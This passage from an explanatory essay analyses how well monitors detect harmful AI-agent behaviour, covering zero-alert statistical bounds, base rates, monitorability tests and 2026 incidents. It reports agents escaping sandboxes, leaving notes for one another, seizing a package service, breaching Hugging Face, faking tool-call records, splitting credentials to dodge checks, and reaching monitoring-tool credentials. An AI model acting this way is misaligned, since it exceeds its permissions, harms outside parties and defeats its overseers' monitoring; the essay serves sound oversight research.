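OpenAI found misses of this sort when it looked for cases similar to the one on 20 September. According to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* (OpenAI suspends training of its most advanced AI models), other agents had also reached outside services through DNS, and the monitoring system had not flagged all these cases at the expected severity. Sometimes an alert was misinterpreted. An agent's failure to get the information it was seeking was taken as a sign that it had not reached the outside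 service, even though its requests had left the sandbox. The relevant evidence was available, but the misreading removed the reason to escalate.

Triggers based on the type of action avoid some of these errors because they ignore the score. But they are configured signals too, and somebody has to think of them in advance. The firm's rule about new accounts would catch the forged invoice, but it would miss a real haulier who bills 940 euros for a 640-euro delivery, because the account is familiar and the amount is below the limit.

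The firm could also have staff check a random sample of the actions the monitor allowed. At a rate of 0.03%, they would find one harmful action for roughly every 3,200 they checked. Those checks would cost about 16,000 euros, which is more than the harm they would uncover. The sample would mainly be useful for testing the scores. If staff checked 1,000 actions that the monitor had scored below 0.05% and found five harmful ones, the firm would have strong evidence that its lower threshold was letting through far more harm than it had agreed to accept.

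## Whether a silent monitor is evidence of safe behaviour

Suppose the wholesale firm's monitor raises no alert for a year. Either the office agent did nothing harmful, or it did harm that the monitor missed. The silence is stronger evidence for the first explanation if the monitor checked many runs and was likely to flag a harmful one.

### From no alerts to an upper bound

Let *p* be the share of runs that are harmful, *s* the monitor's sensitivity, and *n* the number of runs it checks. An alert is true if the run that triggered it was harmful. Each run produces a true alert with probability *ps*. If the runs are independent, the probability of no true alert in *n* runs is (1 − *ps*)^*n*.

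When *ps* is small, this is close to e^(−*nps*), which falls to 5% when *nps* is about 3. If the harm rate were above 3/(*n* × *s*), the monitor would have had a more than 95% chance of raising at least one true alert. That value is the 95% upper bound on the harm rate, and the true rate may be far lower or zero.

For ten million runs without a true alert, the bound is:

| Sensitivity | Upper bound on harmful runs per ten million |
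|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 3.3 |
| 50% | 6 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |
| 0% | No bound |

A monitor that catches only half of harmful runs gives a bound less than twice as high as one that catches 90%, so a mediocre monitor can still support a strong claim if it checks enough runs.

If the monitor has zero sensitivity to a kind of harm, however, the probability of silence is 1 whatever the value of *p*. The agent could do that kind of harm in every run and the log would look the same. The firm therefore needs a separate bound for each kind of harm. A single sensitivity of 90% gives a valid overall bound only if it is an average weighted by each kind's actual share of harmful runs, and nobody knows those shares.

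Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the underlying bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and asks how much a clean result should change somebody's mind. In red-team testing, testers try to provoke a model into harmful behaviour. If 520 prompts provoke no harm, that result is only 1.3 times as likely at a harm rate of one in 2,000 as at one in 1,000, so it barely helps to tell the two rates apart. The test is much better at separating higher rates, since 458 harmless results shift the odds by a factor of ten in favour of one in 200 over one in 100.

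The same comparison works for a monitor. If it detects 90% of harmful runs, ten million runs without an alert are about 90 times as likely at a harm rate of one in two million as at one in a million. If it detects 1%, they are 1.05 times as likely. If it detects none, they are equally likely at either rate, so the silence is no evidence about the harm rate.

A firm may only want to know whether harm has already happened. If the record contains *k* harmful runs, a monitor with sensitivity *s* misses all of them with probability (1 − *s*)^*k*, assuming its misses are independent. At 90% sensitivity, it would miss a single harmful run 10% of the time and miss both of two harmful runs 1% of the time, however long the record is.

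### What ten million silent runs assume

By March 2026, OpenAI's internal monitor had reviewed tens of millions of runs without an alert at its highest severity. Assuming a cautious count of ten million runs and a sensitivity of 90%, the upper bound on the rate of harmful runs would be 3.3 in ten million.

The 90% figure is invented because OpenAI cannot yet confidently measure its monitor's sensitivity in real traffic. The formula also requires the chance that the monitor gives a serious case its highest rating, rather than the chance of any alert, because a case of scheming rated as moderate would leave the count at zero.

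The runs are also not independent, because many use the same model and similar instructions. Suppose they fall into groups of 1,000, and that within each group every run behaves the same way and the monitor gives the same result. Ten million runs then count as only 10,000 independent ones, and the bound rises to 3.3 in 10,000. Kaur discusses an extreme case, a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is being tested. More trials of such a model add little evidence, because they all reflect the same decision.

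The bound also assumes that conditions stay the same. If OpenAI replaces the model or gives the agents a new tool, the old record supports a claim about the new setup only if someone can show that it is similar enough to the old one.

*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a small deployment in which a program checks an AI assistant's output once a day for faults the user has not yet noticed. In 12 days it raised no alert. Even if the program caught every fault and the days were independent, this would only rule out faults on more than about 22% of days. With no alerts, the study's preset rules did not allow it to report what share of alerts were true. Meanwhile, two audits of the code produced 14 findings and 15 further candidates. One fault would have made the assistant cite deleted notes. No fault had yet reached the user, so the program had not missed anything it was supposed to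 catch, even though the assistant had faults.

### Runs that never reach the monitor

If 0.1% of ten million runs bypass the monitor, 10,000 runs go unmonitored, and all of them could be harmful without causing an alert. The upper bound on the rate of harmful runs across the whole system is then about one in 1,000, roughly 3,000 times as high as a bound of 3.3 in ten million.

The firm can avoid this jump by assuming that the unseen runs resemble the others, in which case losing 0.1% of them hardly matters. This assumption is reasonable if a random fault drops some of the records. It is less reasonable if the unseen runs come from unusual set-ups with their own tools, and it fails if an agent can choose to work outside the monitor's coverage.

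*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside AI companies could test whether agents can make their traffic bypass the monitor. It also states that developers do not disclose what share of internal agent activity they monitor. OpenAI gave a figure in March, but only for coding agents. Even complete records may not be enough, because agents in the Hugging Face incident learned to fake the tool calls recorded in their transcripts. Any second record used to check coverage must therefore be one the agent cannot write to.

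### Why most alerts are false when harm is rare

The bound depends on there being no true alerts, so somebody has to separate true alerts from false ones. Suppose one run in 100,000 is harmful, the monitor has 99% sensitivity, and its false-alarm rate is 1%. Ten million runs would give these results:

| | Harmful runs (100) | Harmless runs (9,999,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 99 | 99,999 |
| No alert | 1 | 9,899,901 |

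Only about one alert in 1,000 flags a harmful run, even though the monitor correctly classifies about 99% of harmful runs and about 99% of harmless ones. People tend to overlook this because they commit the base-rate fallacy, judging an alert by the monitor's accuracy and forgetting how rare harm is.

*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to software that detects break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small installation with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, its false-alarm rate would have to be about one in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits such a system more than its sensitivity does, and expected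 staff to learn to ignore an alarm that was usually wrong. The figures were assumptions, but the argument holds whenever harmless events vastly outnumber harmful ones.

Axelsson also described the same fallacy in reverse. In the table above, 99.99999% of the runs without an alert are harmless, mainly because harm is rare. The figure would still be 99.999% if the monitor had zero sensitivity, so a high figure doesn't show that the monitor works.

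False alarms also weaken the zero-alert bound. Suppose staff have time to examine only 1,000 of the 100,000 alerts, chosen at random, and find no harm. A harmful run has about a 1% chance of being both flagged and examined (0.99 × 0.01), so the bound rises from about 3 to about 300 harmful runs in ten million. Staff would do better to examine the alerts with the highest scores, if the scores rank harmful runs near the top.

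### Where a figure for sensitivity comes from

Companies mostly estimate sensitivity with planted test cases. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a 2026 paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes how OpenAI and Anthropic do this. The two companies construct transcripts in which an agent takes harmful actions that a misaligned model might take, and check whether the monitor flags them. Since they know which transcripts are harmful, they can count the misses.

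GovAI points out that the resulting figure is informative only if the planted attacks resemble real ones. If the same people write the attacks and the monitor's instructions, they may well overlook the same harms in both.

A cleverer method gives a model the opportunity to misbehave and infers from the outcome whether it did. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues set models coding tasks that cannot be completed honestly. If a model's code passes all the tests, the model must have cheated, even though nobody told it to cheat or scripted how. This is closer to unplanned misbehaviour, but it covers only situations designed to tempt the model.

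A firm can test its current monitor by replaying real incidents, but only those that somebody noticed. GovAI raises this objection to OpenAI's comparison of its alerts with employees' reports, which may cover only obvious misbehaviour. Suppose there were 100 harmful runs, 20 obvious and 80 subtle, and employees reported ten of the obvious ones. A monitor that caught all the obvious runs and none of the subtle ones would catch every run the employees reported, but its sensitivity would be only 20%.

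### Auditing the runs that raised no alert

A random audit can find harm that nobody has noticed or imagined. Staff draw runs at random from those the monitor passed and examine them closely. If they find nothing harmful in 3,000 runs, the upper bound on the harmful share of passed runs is 3/3,000, or one in 1,000. At that bound, 10,000 of every ten million passed runs could be harmful. To lower the bound to one in 100,000, staff would have to audit 300,000 runs without finding any harm.

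The calculation also assumes that auditors recognise every harmful run they examine. If they recognise half, the bound doubles to two in 1,000.

A new kind of harm can also be missed because an auditor may need several examples to see a pattern. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) assumes that an audit will find any new type of misalignment that occurs at least ten times in the sample, and calculates how common a type must be to occur that often almost certainly. For example, if there are at most ten new types and the chance of missing any of them should stay below 5%, each type has to occur about 20 times on average, which is one in 5,000 conversations in a sample of 100,000. Rarer types may go undetected, and the assumption that ten occurrences are enough could be wrong.

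A related method estimates how likely the next run is to show a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet. The classic estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953, divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of observations. If auditors find 12 kinds of failure exactly once each in 1,000 runs, the chance that the next run shows a new kind is about 1.2%, however many other kinds they have seen repeatedly.

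*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) develops an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. The bound remains valid even if developers check it after every run and stop as soon as they like the result. The researchers tested it on about 5,000 recorded coding-agent sessions, in which a language model had identified the failures and sorted them into 538 kinds. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to show, with 95% confidence, that this chance was below 10%. When a cheap automatic labeller did most of the labelling, they needed only 896 carefully checked labels, but the number of sessions rose to 8,943.

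This is the most direct attempt to measure unanticipated harms, and it answers part of the sceptics' case, since a developer can estimate how often new harms will turn up without a complete list of them. But with the automatic labeller, the guarantee holds only if every true failure has some chance of being checked correctly. Li and colleagues' bound therefore does not cover harms that would look innocent even to a careful auditor. The 10% threshold is also far from the rates that matter for serious harm.

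### How readable a model's reasoning is

OpenAI's monitors get much of their sensitivity from reading the agent's chain of thought. Guan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, measure how well this works with a score that multiplies the monitor's sensitivity by the share of negative cases it correctly passes. A perfect monitor scores 1 and a coin toss scores 0.25. They use three kinds of test:

- In an intervention test, researchers change the prompt, for instance by adding that a professor favours answer D. If the model then chooses D more often, a monitor should be able to find the hint's influence in its reasoning.
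- In a process test, the model solves a problem whose known solutions all require particular theorems. If the answer is correct, the monitor should find one of these solutions in the reasoning.
- In an outcome test, such as the impossible coding tasks, the result shows whether the model misbehaved, and the monitor has to recognise this from the transcript.

Guan and colleagues found that monitors that read only a model's reasoning did much better than monitors that read only its actions and final answers. Longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. The clearest misses came from tasks where the tools were broken and the model claimed to have finished. A lie that simple requires no working out, so the reasoning may contain no trace of it. Monitoring by actions alone was so weak that the researchers doubt whether people could safely rely on future systems that offer nothing else to monitor.

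The score leaves out how common misbehaviour is so that researchers can compare models that misbehave at different rates. The monitor in the base-rate example would score 0.98 (0.99 × 0.99), even though only one in 1,000 of its alerts is true. A high score therefore means that the monitor misses only a small share of misbehaviour, but staff cannot use it to judge how far to trust an alert.

Guan, Wang and colleagues released most of the test data in April (*Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, 2026). By then OpenAI had also added results for o3, GPT-5 Thinking, GPT-5.2 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Thinking to those models' system cards. With the release, the researchers corrected an earlier finding. In one test, which gave models a reason to answer badly on purpose, the score had appeared to fall late in training. The model had apparently stopped answering badly on purpose, so the test counted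 ordinary mistakes as deliberate ones that the monitor had failed to explain. The corrected method marks results from about training step 600 onwards as too unreliable to report.

That correction removed a false alarm about declining readability. The original study found that reinforcement learning did not materially reduce readability in the models of that time, but in September OpenAI reported a substantial decrease for GPT-6 Astra. Developers should therefore measure sensitivity again on each new model before applying the zero-alert bound.

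### What outsiders can infer from published results

Anthropic and OpenAI use offline monitoring, which reviews actions after they have happened. GovAI concluded that outsiders cannot assess how effective this monitoring is overall from what the two companies publish. GovAI knew of no other company that had published anything on the subject.

Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag planted attacks, but not how often the flagged transcripts get past later filters and reach a person. Suppose a monitor flags 95% of attacks, the filters keep 60% of those, and reviewers escalate 80% of what they receive. Only about 46% of attacks then lead to action, so anyone who put 95% into the zero-alert formula would get a bound less than half the correct value.

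GovAI asks companies to publish the share of output they monitor in each type of deployment, the share of planted attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time between an attack and its detection. An outsider could use these figures to calculate the sensitivity of the whole process. That sensitivity would apply only to attacks like the planted ones, so GovAI also asks companies to make the planted attacks realistic.

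### Failure rates too low to show by testing

For the worst harms, even 3 in ten million may be too many. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) examines the same problem in aircraft and other safety-critical machines. Critical systems in civil aviation must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. This requirement is reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of one such failure in 30 years.

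Littlewood and Strigini show that if a program has run for *T* hours without failing, and the observer started with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will run a further *t* hours without failing is *T*/(*T* + *t*). This is one half when *t* equals *T*, so an observer who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must first watch the program run that long without failing. On a single machine, that would take about 114,000 years.

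The same formula applies roughly to agents if we count runs instead of hours. After ten million runs that a perfect monitor has found harmless, there is an even chance that the next ten million will all be harmless, but only about a 9% chance that the next hundred million will be. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence than it may seem for a company that plans to expand its use of agents tenfold.

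Correcting faults as they appear helps less over time, because testers tend to start by finding the faults that cause failures most often. In one data set that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while the total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

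An observer can also use other evidence, such as a simple design or a development method with a good record. Littlewood and Strigini think this helps, but not enough. If a method has produced ten successful products out of ten, an observer with no prior opinion should give the eleventh an 11/12 chance of success, or about 92%. To conclude after 1,000 hours of testing that a program has even odds of lasting a million hours, the observer would essentially have to believe it already. AI agents have a shorter history than aircraft software, and developers replace their models every few months, so a strong prior belief about them is even harder to justify.

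### What evidence would settle the dispute

Defenders and sceptics can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about the monitor's sensitivity to harms that nobody has listed. To narrow that disagreement, a team that has never seen the monitor's instructions could invent new kinds of harm, carry them out in realistic conditions, and count how many the whole process, including human review, catches. If the process caught 85% of the new harms and 90% of the familiar ones, silence would be good evidence about a wide range of harms. If it caught only 20% of the new harms and still caught 90% of the familiar ones, the bound for unlisted harms would be at least four and a half times as high as the bound for familiar ones. There would be no bound for kinds of harm that the process never caught.

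Random audits would check the result against harm that nobody staged. The auditors would need information the monitor lacked, such as bank statements or a customer's account of what arrived. Finding even one harmful run among 3,000 would suggest that the monitor had missed about 3,300 in ten million, though the true number could be anywhere from about 80 to 19,000. Even 80 is far above the 3.3 that the zero-alert bound gives at 90% sensitivity, so the company would have to give up that sensitivity or another of its assumptions. Finding new kinds of harm at a steady rate as audits continued would support the sceptics, and a falling rate would support the defenders.

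Neither test can resolve the question for extremely rare harms. Kaur calculates that if one possible harm rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the other is half that, even 100,000 clean trials cannot double the odds in favour of the lower rate. For harm that rare, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger tests of this kind and base their claims on other evidence.

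## What monitors missed and caught in the incidents of 2026

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents did things that nobody had written a signal for. Accounts published afterwards record who noticed first, and when. In the best-documented case, OpenAI's monitoring raised alerts on 27 June and 5 July, but its agents still broke into Hugging Face on 11 July.

### Five kinds of failure

A monitor can fail in at least five ways, and each needs a different remedy:

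| Failure | Example from 2026 | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor applied | OpenAI's reasoning monitors did not run on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face breach | Wider coverage |
| No signal for the behaviour | Agents left notes for one another using access that OpenAI had given them | A signal for contact between separate runs |
| Harm visible only across steps or agents | A model split a blocked credential into two fragments, so that no single step showed the whole of it | Reviewing whole sessions and comparing runs |
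| A warning seen but not understood | Staff traced an alert to an evaluation and let the evaluation continue | Fixed rules on when to stop a run and whom to tell |
| An alert that came too late | The alert that led OpenAI to the breach came six days after the breach had ended | Earlier signals and faster review |

Adding signals would directly fix only one kind of failure, a missing signal. An incident can also involve several failures, and one can hide another. If a monitor isn't running, for example, nobody finds out whether its signals would have matched.

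### The Hugging Face breach as a detection record

The breach grew out of ExploitGym, an evaluation in which OpenAI measures how well its models can attack software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they could reach an internal service that supplied approved software packages. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and OpenAI's technical report on the incident, both published on 26 August, give these dates:

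| Date | What the agents did | What people or monitors noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run left a note in the package service, asking other agents for a missing file | No alert recorded |
| Late May | Agents exchanged more notes and reached the internet | An internal team saw an agent doing both |
| 26–27 June | Agents took administrator control of the package service | A security tool detected network scanning, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
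| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity put the service out of action | A monitoring alert led staff to the takeover, and they rebuilt the service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | No alert recorded |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected an intruder and disclosed the breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Agents took over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure | A security tool flagged unusual account activity |
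| 20 July | | Staff connected OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face breach |

OpenAI took 69 days from the first note to connect its agents with the breach. For much of that time, some of its staff knew something was wrong. On 27 June, the people who investigated the alert worked out that agents were using the package service as a message board. But when the service failed a week later, the leaders responsible for the response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered.

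Staff treated the outage as a security fault in one service, so they removed the exposed credentials, blocked the known weakness and rebuilt the service. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. Cybersecurity evaluations resumed on 7 July, and within about a day agents had found another way onto the internet.

Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer that wanted to know whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

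Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems set off the alert of 19 July, so that alert did not come from the breach either. OpenAI's technical report treats this attack as separate from the events that led to the breach of Hugging Face. While investigating the attack, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems after 13 July, OpenAI might have learned of its part in the breach only from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their records.

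Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents could read 956 stored secrets, including sensor credentials for OpenAI's cybersecurity monitoring tool. Such credentials might let an agent interfere with the tool meant to detect it.

### Missing monitors and missing signals

The lack of monitoring explains much of the breach itself. OpenAI had reasoning monitors on many of its most advanced training runs and on most staff use of its coding agents, but not on these evaluations. People familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that models under evaluation run on a separate system that is not monitored by default, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*. They also said that evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

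The agents described their actions openly in their reasoning. One wrote that it was "attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and another refused to join in because it recognised the activity as hacking. A reviewing model with a general instruction to flag agents that exceed their task would probably have caught this. After the incident, OpenAI tested its auto-review system, which checks risky tool calls before they run, on a sample of the recorded runs. In these preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run.

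The lack of monitoring is a weaker explanation for what happened in May. OpenAI had given all the agents the same credentials to download packages. The agents used these to write their first notes, without exploiting any vulnerability, so a rule against unauthorised access had nothing to match. If a reasoning monitor was running on that training run, either it had no signal for agents leaving each other notes or nobody acted on its alert. After the incident, OpenAI drew up a list of behaviours that require escalation, which includes unauthorised coordination between agents.

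OpenAI also found that a signal for this behaviour can be badly chosen. It retrospectively measured how often agents communicated without permission in one of the training runs that had produced the model mainly responsible for the breach. The overall rate stayed roughly constant while the rate of serious cases, such as sharing data an agent was not supposed to share, rose sharply. A monitor that raised an alert only when the overall rate rose would have missed this increase.

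The three alerts that did fire were for network scanning, an outage and unusual account activity. They respond to side effects of many kinds of trouble, so OpenAI could set them without foreseeing a message board. This is the best evidence in the incident that configured signals can detect behaviour nobody anticipated. But such a signal can fire only after the side effect occurs, and it reveals little about the cause. For example, the same outage alert could fire because agents crowded onto a secret message board or because of an ordinary overload.

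Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, applies a similar idea to conversations. A reasoning model searches users' responses to an AI system for signs that the system has done something wrong, then tries to diagnose the fault. Nobody has to list the faults first, because the signal is a user's annoyance or puzzlement. The method depends on a user noticing the problem and reacting to it. The agents in ExploitGym had no such user, and neither would the wholesale firm's office agent if it paid a forged invoice that looked genuine to everyone.

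### What OpenAI's replay can show

When OpenAI replayed the incident in October, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents' escape and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes responders would have had time to interrupt the agents "well before our models were able to access external services", according to the Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. Diario TI notes that OpenAI ran the test itself and that nobody has published an independent check.

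The replay shows that the evidence was in the transcripts and that a monitor could recognise it quickly enough to matter. This supports OpenAI's view that gaps in coverage were a large part of the problem.

But OpenAI probably tested the monitor on a case that had helped to shape it. OpenAI reports that when it reviewed past training and evaluation runs over the summer, it used what it had learned from its investigation to make the monitor more sensitive to the types of behaviour seen in the incident. The monitor in the October replay very likely included those improvements.

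For example, suppose the wholesale firm responds to the forged haulier's invoice by adding a signal for any bank account that differs from the one on earlier invoices. It then replays the forged invoice, and the signal fires. This confirms that the firm wrote the signal correctly, but shows almost nothing about whether its monitor will catch the next fraud, which may be a real haulier charging for deliveries that never took place.

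OpenAI found a milder form of this effect in another test. According to Diario TI, monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than monitors built on two other OpenAI models, but OpenAI acknowledged that this was partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol.

A replay with the monitor as it stood on 7 July would be more informative. If the old monitor also raised an early alert, missing coverage would be enough to explain why OpenAI's reasoning monitors raised no alarm. If it did not, OpenAI would also have lacked the right signals, and running the old monitor on every evaluation would not have prevented the breach.

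The 30 hours also suggest that the replay did not cover the incident from the start. The log in OpenAI's technical report shows that the agents returned to the internet at 00:06 on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first extracted secrets from Hugging Face. OpenAI may therefore be counting from a later escape, such as one on the night of 9 July. A monitor that had recognised the notes in May would have given about two months' warning, but those notes were the behaviour nobody had expected, and the replay result is not evidence that the monitor would have flagged them.

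Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, raises another objection, that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's transcript is different from running an alert system across millions of them. In a replay, everyone knows which transcripts matter, whereas in normal operation the same alert arrives among false ones, and whoever receives it has to decide whether to stop expensive research. OpenAI's staff faced that decision on 27 June and let the evaluation continue, so an alert 30 hours before the breach might not have prevented it. OpenAI's August rule, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, makes a repeat less likely.

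Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may also be harder to monitor than those in the recordings. OpenAI found that the agents in the incident described their attempts to deceive very explicitly in their reasoning, so the replay doesn't show how well the same monitor would do with a model that wrote down less of what it was doing.

### Tests on new behaviour

On 20 September, a model escaped during training, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged the escape within 15 minutes. This is better evidence than the replay because it was a new event. The model used a route that OpenAI had not closed, so the monitoring caught an unexpected method.

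After July, however, OpenAI was watching closely for agents that escaped onto the internet, so this kind of harm was expected. The September alert therefore shows that a monitor can recognise a known harm when it happens in a new way, but not that it would recognise a new kind of harm.

It is also a single success, which at the usual 95% confidence level cannot rule out that the monitor catches only one such escape in 20. A monitor that weak would still have a 5% chance of catching the first one. OpenAI's system rated similar escapes too low, which is a further reason for caution.

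OpenAI's pre-deployment tests had missed some behaviors of the long-running model that escaped its sandbox to post results on GitHub. According to OpenAI, limited, monitored use revealed the problem. The company paused access and turned the failures into new tests, in addition to the new session-wide monitor.

OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the remaining misses to be of low severity. In one miss, the model explored other computers on OpenAI's network without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some used for other employees' work. In another, it issued a command to end every process on the machine that it had permission to end. The command timed out and did no harm, but it could have destroyed somebody's work. The severity rating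 might have been higher if it had been based on that potential harm.

OpenAI published this account on 20 July and wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its security staff were linking other agents to the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI's statement covered one closely watched deployment, while the breach had come from evaluations where the reasoning monitors were not running.

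According to Diario TI, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, reported in October that agents could have weakened the version of OpenAI's internal monitoring in use until 21 July.

### Criteria that miss harm people already know about

After an alert, somebody has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report to others. Organisations and governments write criteria for this decision, and the criteria can fail in the same ways as a monitor's signals. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten incidents and then varied the details to see when the outcome changed.

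The criteria led to escalation in five incidents, a lower-level alert in two and no response in three. They worked reliably when a single severe event had a clear beginning and a clear link to AI. One such event was a spying campaign in which state-sponsored hackers used Claude Code. Anthropic detected and disrupted the campaign. Gomez and colleagues identify four features of existing rules that cause other incidents to be missed.

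Many rules take effect only after confirmed harm. Under SB 53, California's law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer may see the theft but never learn what the thieves did with the model. Public health authorities solved this problem by making certain events reportable by themselves. For example, a country must report even a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization. An AI company could escalate every case in which an agent reaches the internet from an isolated environment, even if the agent has done no damage.

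Rules also tend to assess incidents one at a time. At the peak, users of the image generator Grok created about 6,700 sexualised images an hour of people who had not consented. A single image might be rated moderately severe, but the whole pattern was far worse. European financial regulation already requires firms to combine computer incidents that have the same root cause.

That principle might have helped at OpenAI. The observation in late May, the alert of 27 June and the outage of 4 July all involved agents misusing the same package service. Anyone who had connected the three events on 5 July, six days before the breach began, would have seen a campaign lasting several weeks. But someone had to recognise that the events shared a cause, and the knowledge needed for that was spread across different teams.

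Other thresholds are either hard to apply or very high. The EU's AI Act includes breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights in its definition of a serious incident, but no entry in a developer's logs is labelled as such a breach. SB 53's thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, are clear, but an incident can harm thousands of people and still fall below them.

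Some harms have no clear beginning or end. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. A rule designed for single events will either fire constantly or never fire. Gomez and colleagues recommend handling such harms the way banks handle fraud. Banks measure their normal level of losses and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. AI companies would have to agree on what to count and measure it continuously. This approach would also raise no alarm if the normal level were already too high.

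In one of the three discarded incidents, OpenAI allegedly did not alert the authorities after its systems had flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The incident was discarded because the first criterion is whether AI caused the harm, and AI had not caused the attack. If the allegation is correct, the monitoring signal worked and the failure was in the company's response to it.

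The study also describes what Gomez and colleagues call detection asymmetry, in which developers can usually see a danger developing but not the harm that follows, while the people who could assess the harm cannot see where it came from. The Hugging Face breach fits this pattern, since OpenAI had the agents' transcripts but did not know that they had broken into another company, and Hugging Face saw the break-in but did not know whose agents they were. European reporting rules might not have led the two companies to share what they knew. Küsters argues that the incident probably falls outside the AI Act because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market.

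The findings are tentative. The researchers tested criteria they had designed themselves, and they acknowledge that other assessors might have judged some cases differently. Their severity ratings are also hard to reconcile. When they applied the scale's numerical descriptions, neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached the fourth of its five levels in any category, yet both incidents count as escalated for severity. This result seems to have depended on a judgement that the combined harm was severe, although the scale had no method for calculating combined harm.

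### What known incidents cannot show

These incidents are known only because somebody noticed them, so they don't show what share of all incidents monitors catch. Suppose company A has 50 harmful incidents in a year. Its monitor catches five, outsiders discover another five, and nobody learns of the other 40. Company B has ten, and its monitor catches five while outsiders discover the rest. Both companies publish a list of ten incidents, half of them caught by the monitor, but A's monitor caught 10% of all the company's incidents and B's caught 50%.

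OpenAI's agents, blocked from posting elsewhere, began writing on a public wiki. A moderator restored the front page nine times. After the agents stopped on 22 June, the moderator spent five more weeks cleaning up. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI blocked its agents from posting*, no automated system caught any of this. Four researchers later found the case by working out what sort of website a blocked agent would look for and then searching for it. Without their search, the wiki might never have appeared on any list of AI incidents.

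Publicity about one incident can also prompt companies to disclose others. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during testing. A rise in known incidents may partly reflect more searching and openness.

*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) cites a study by Yan and colleagues, which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents in cloud services that run generative AI. These incidents include ordinary technical faults, so the figure doesn't measure how often monitors miss a misbehaving agent. It also excludes any incident that neither people nor monitors noticed.

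Monitoring can also look worse than it is because its failures are more likely to become public than its successes. A breach that reaches another company attracts reporters and official investigations, but when a monitor stops an agent at its first forbidden step, the only record may be an unpublished internal log. Known incidents can prove that a particular failure is possible and help engineers find its cause, but counting them cannot show how often monitors succeed.

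A prospective test could produce one. The company would freeze its monitor and instructions on a stated date, and decide in advance what counts as an incident and how quickly an alert must arrive. It would then record every alert and what staff concluded from it. Meanwhile, people with no access to those alerts would look for incidents in other ways, such as reviewing outside complaints and other companies' server records, and closely reading randomly chosen runs. At the end, the company would compare the two lists and record which of the five failures had occurred in each incident the monitor missed. Any change to the monitor would start a new test, so that a monitor changed in response to an incident could not be credited with catching it.

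The company should also stage incidents, including new kinds of harm, in its normal traffic and without warning the staff on call. This would test whether people recognise a real alert among false ones and act on it, which a replay cannot do.

A useful result would require a fair number of incidents. If the monitor caught all of ten new incidents, the company could be 95% confident that it catches at least 74% of incidents like those. To raise that figure to 90% with the same confidence, the monitor would have to catch 29 out of 29. Companies try to avoid real incidents, so most of the 29 would have to be staged, and staged incidents may not resemble real ones.

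## How well human reviewers judge what is sent to them

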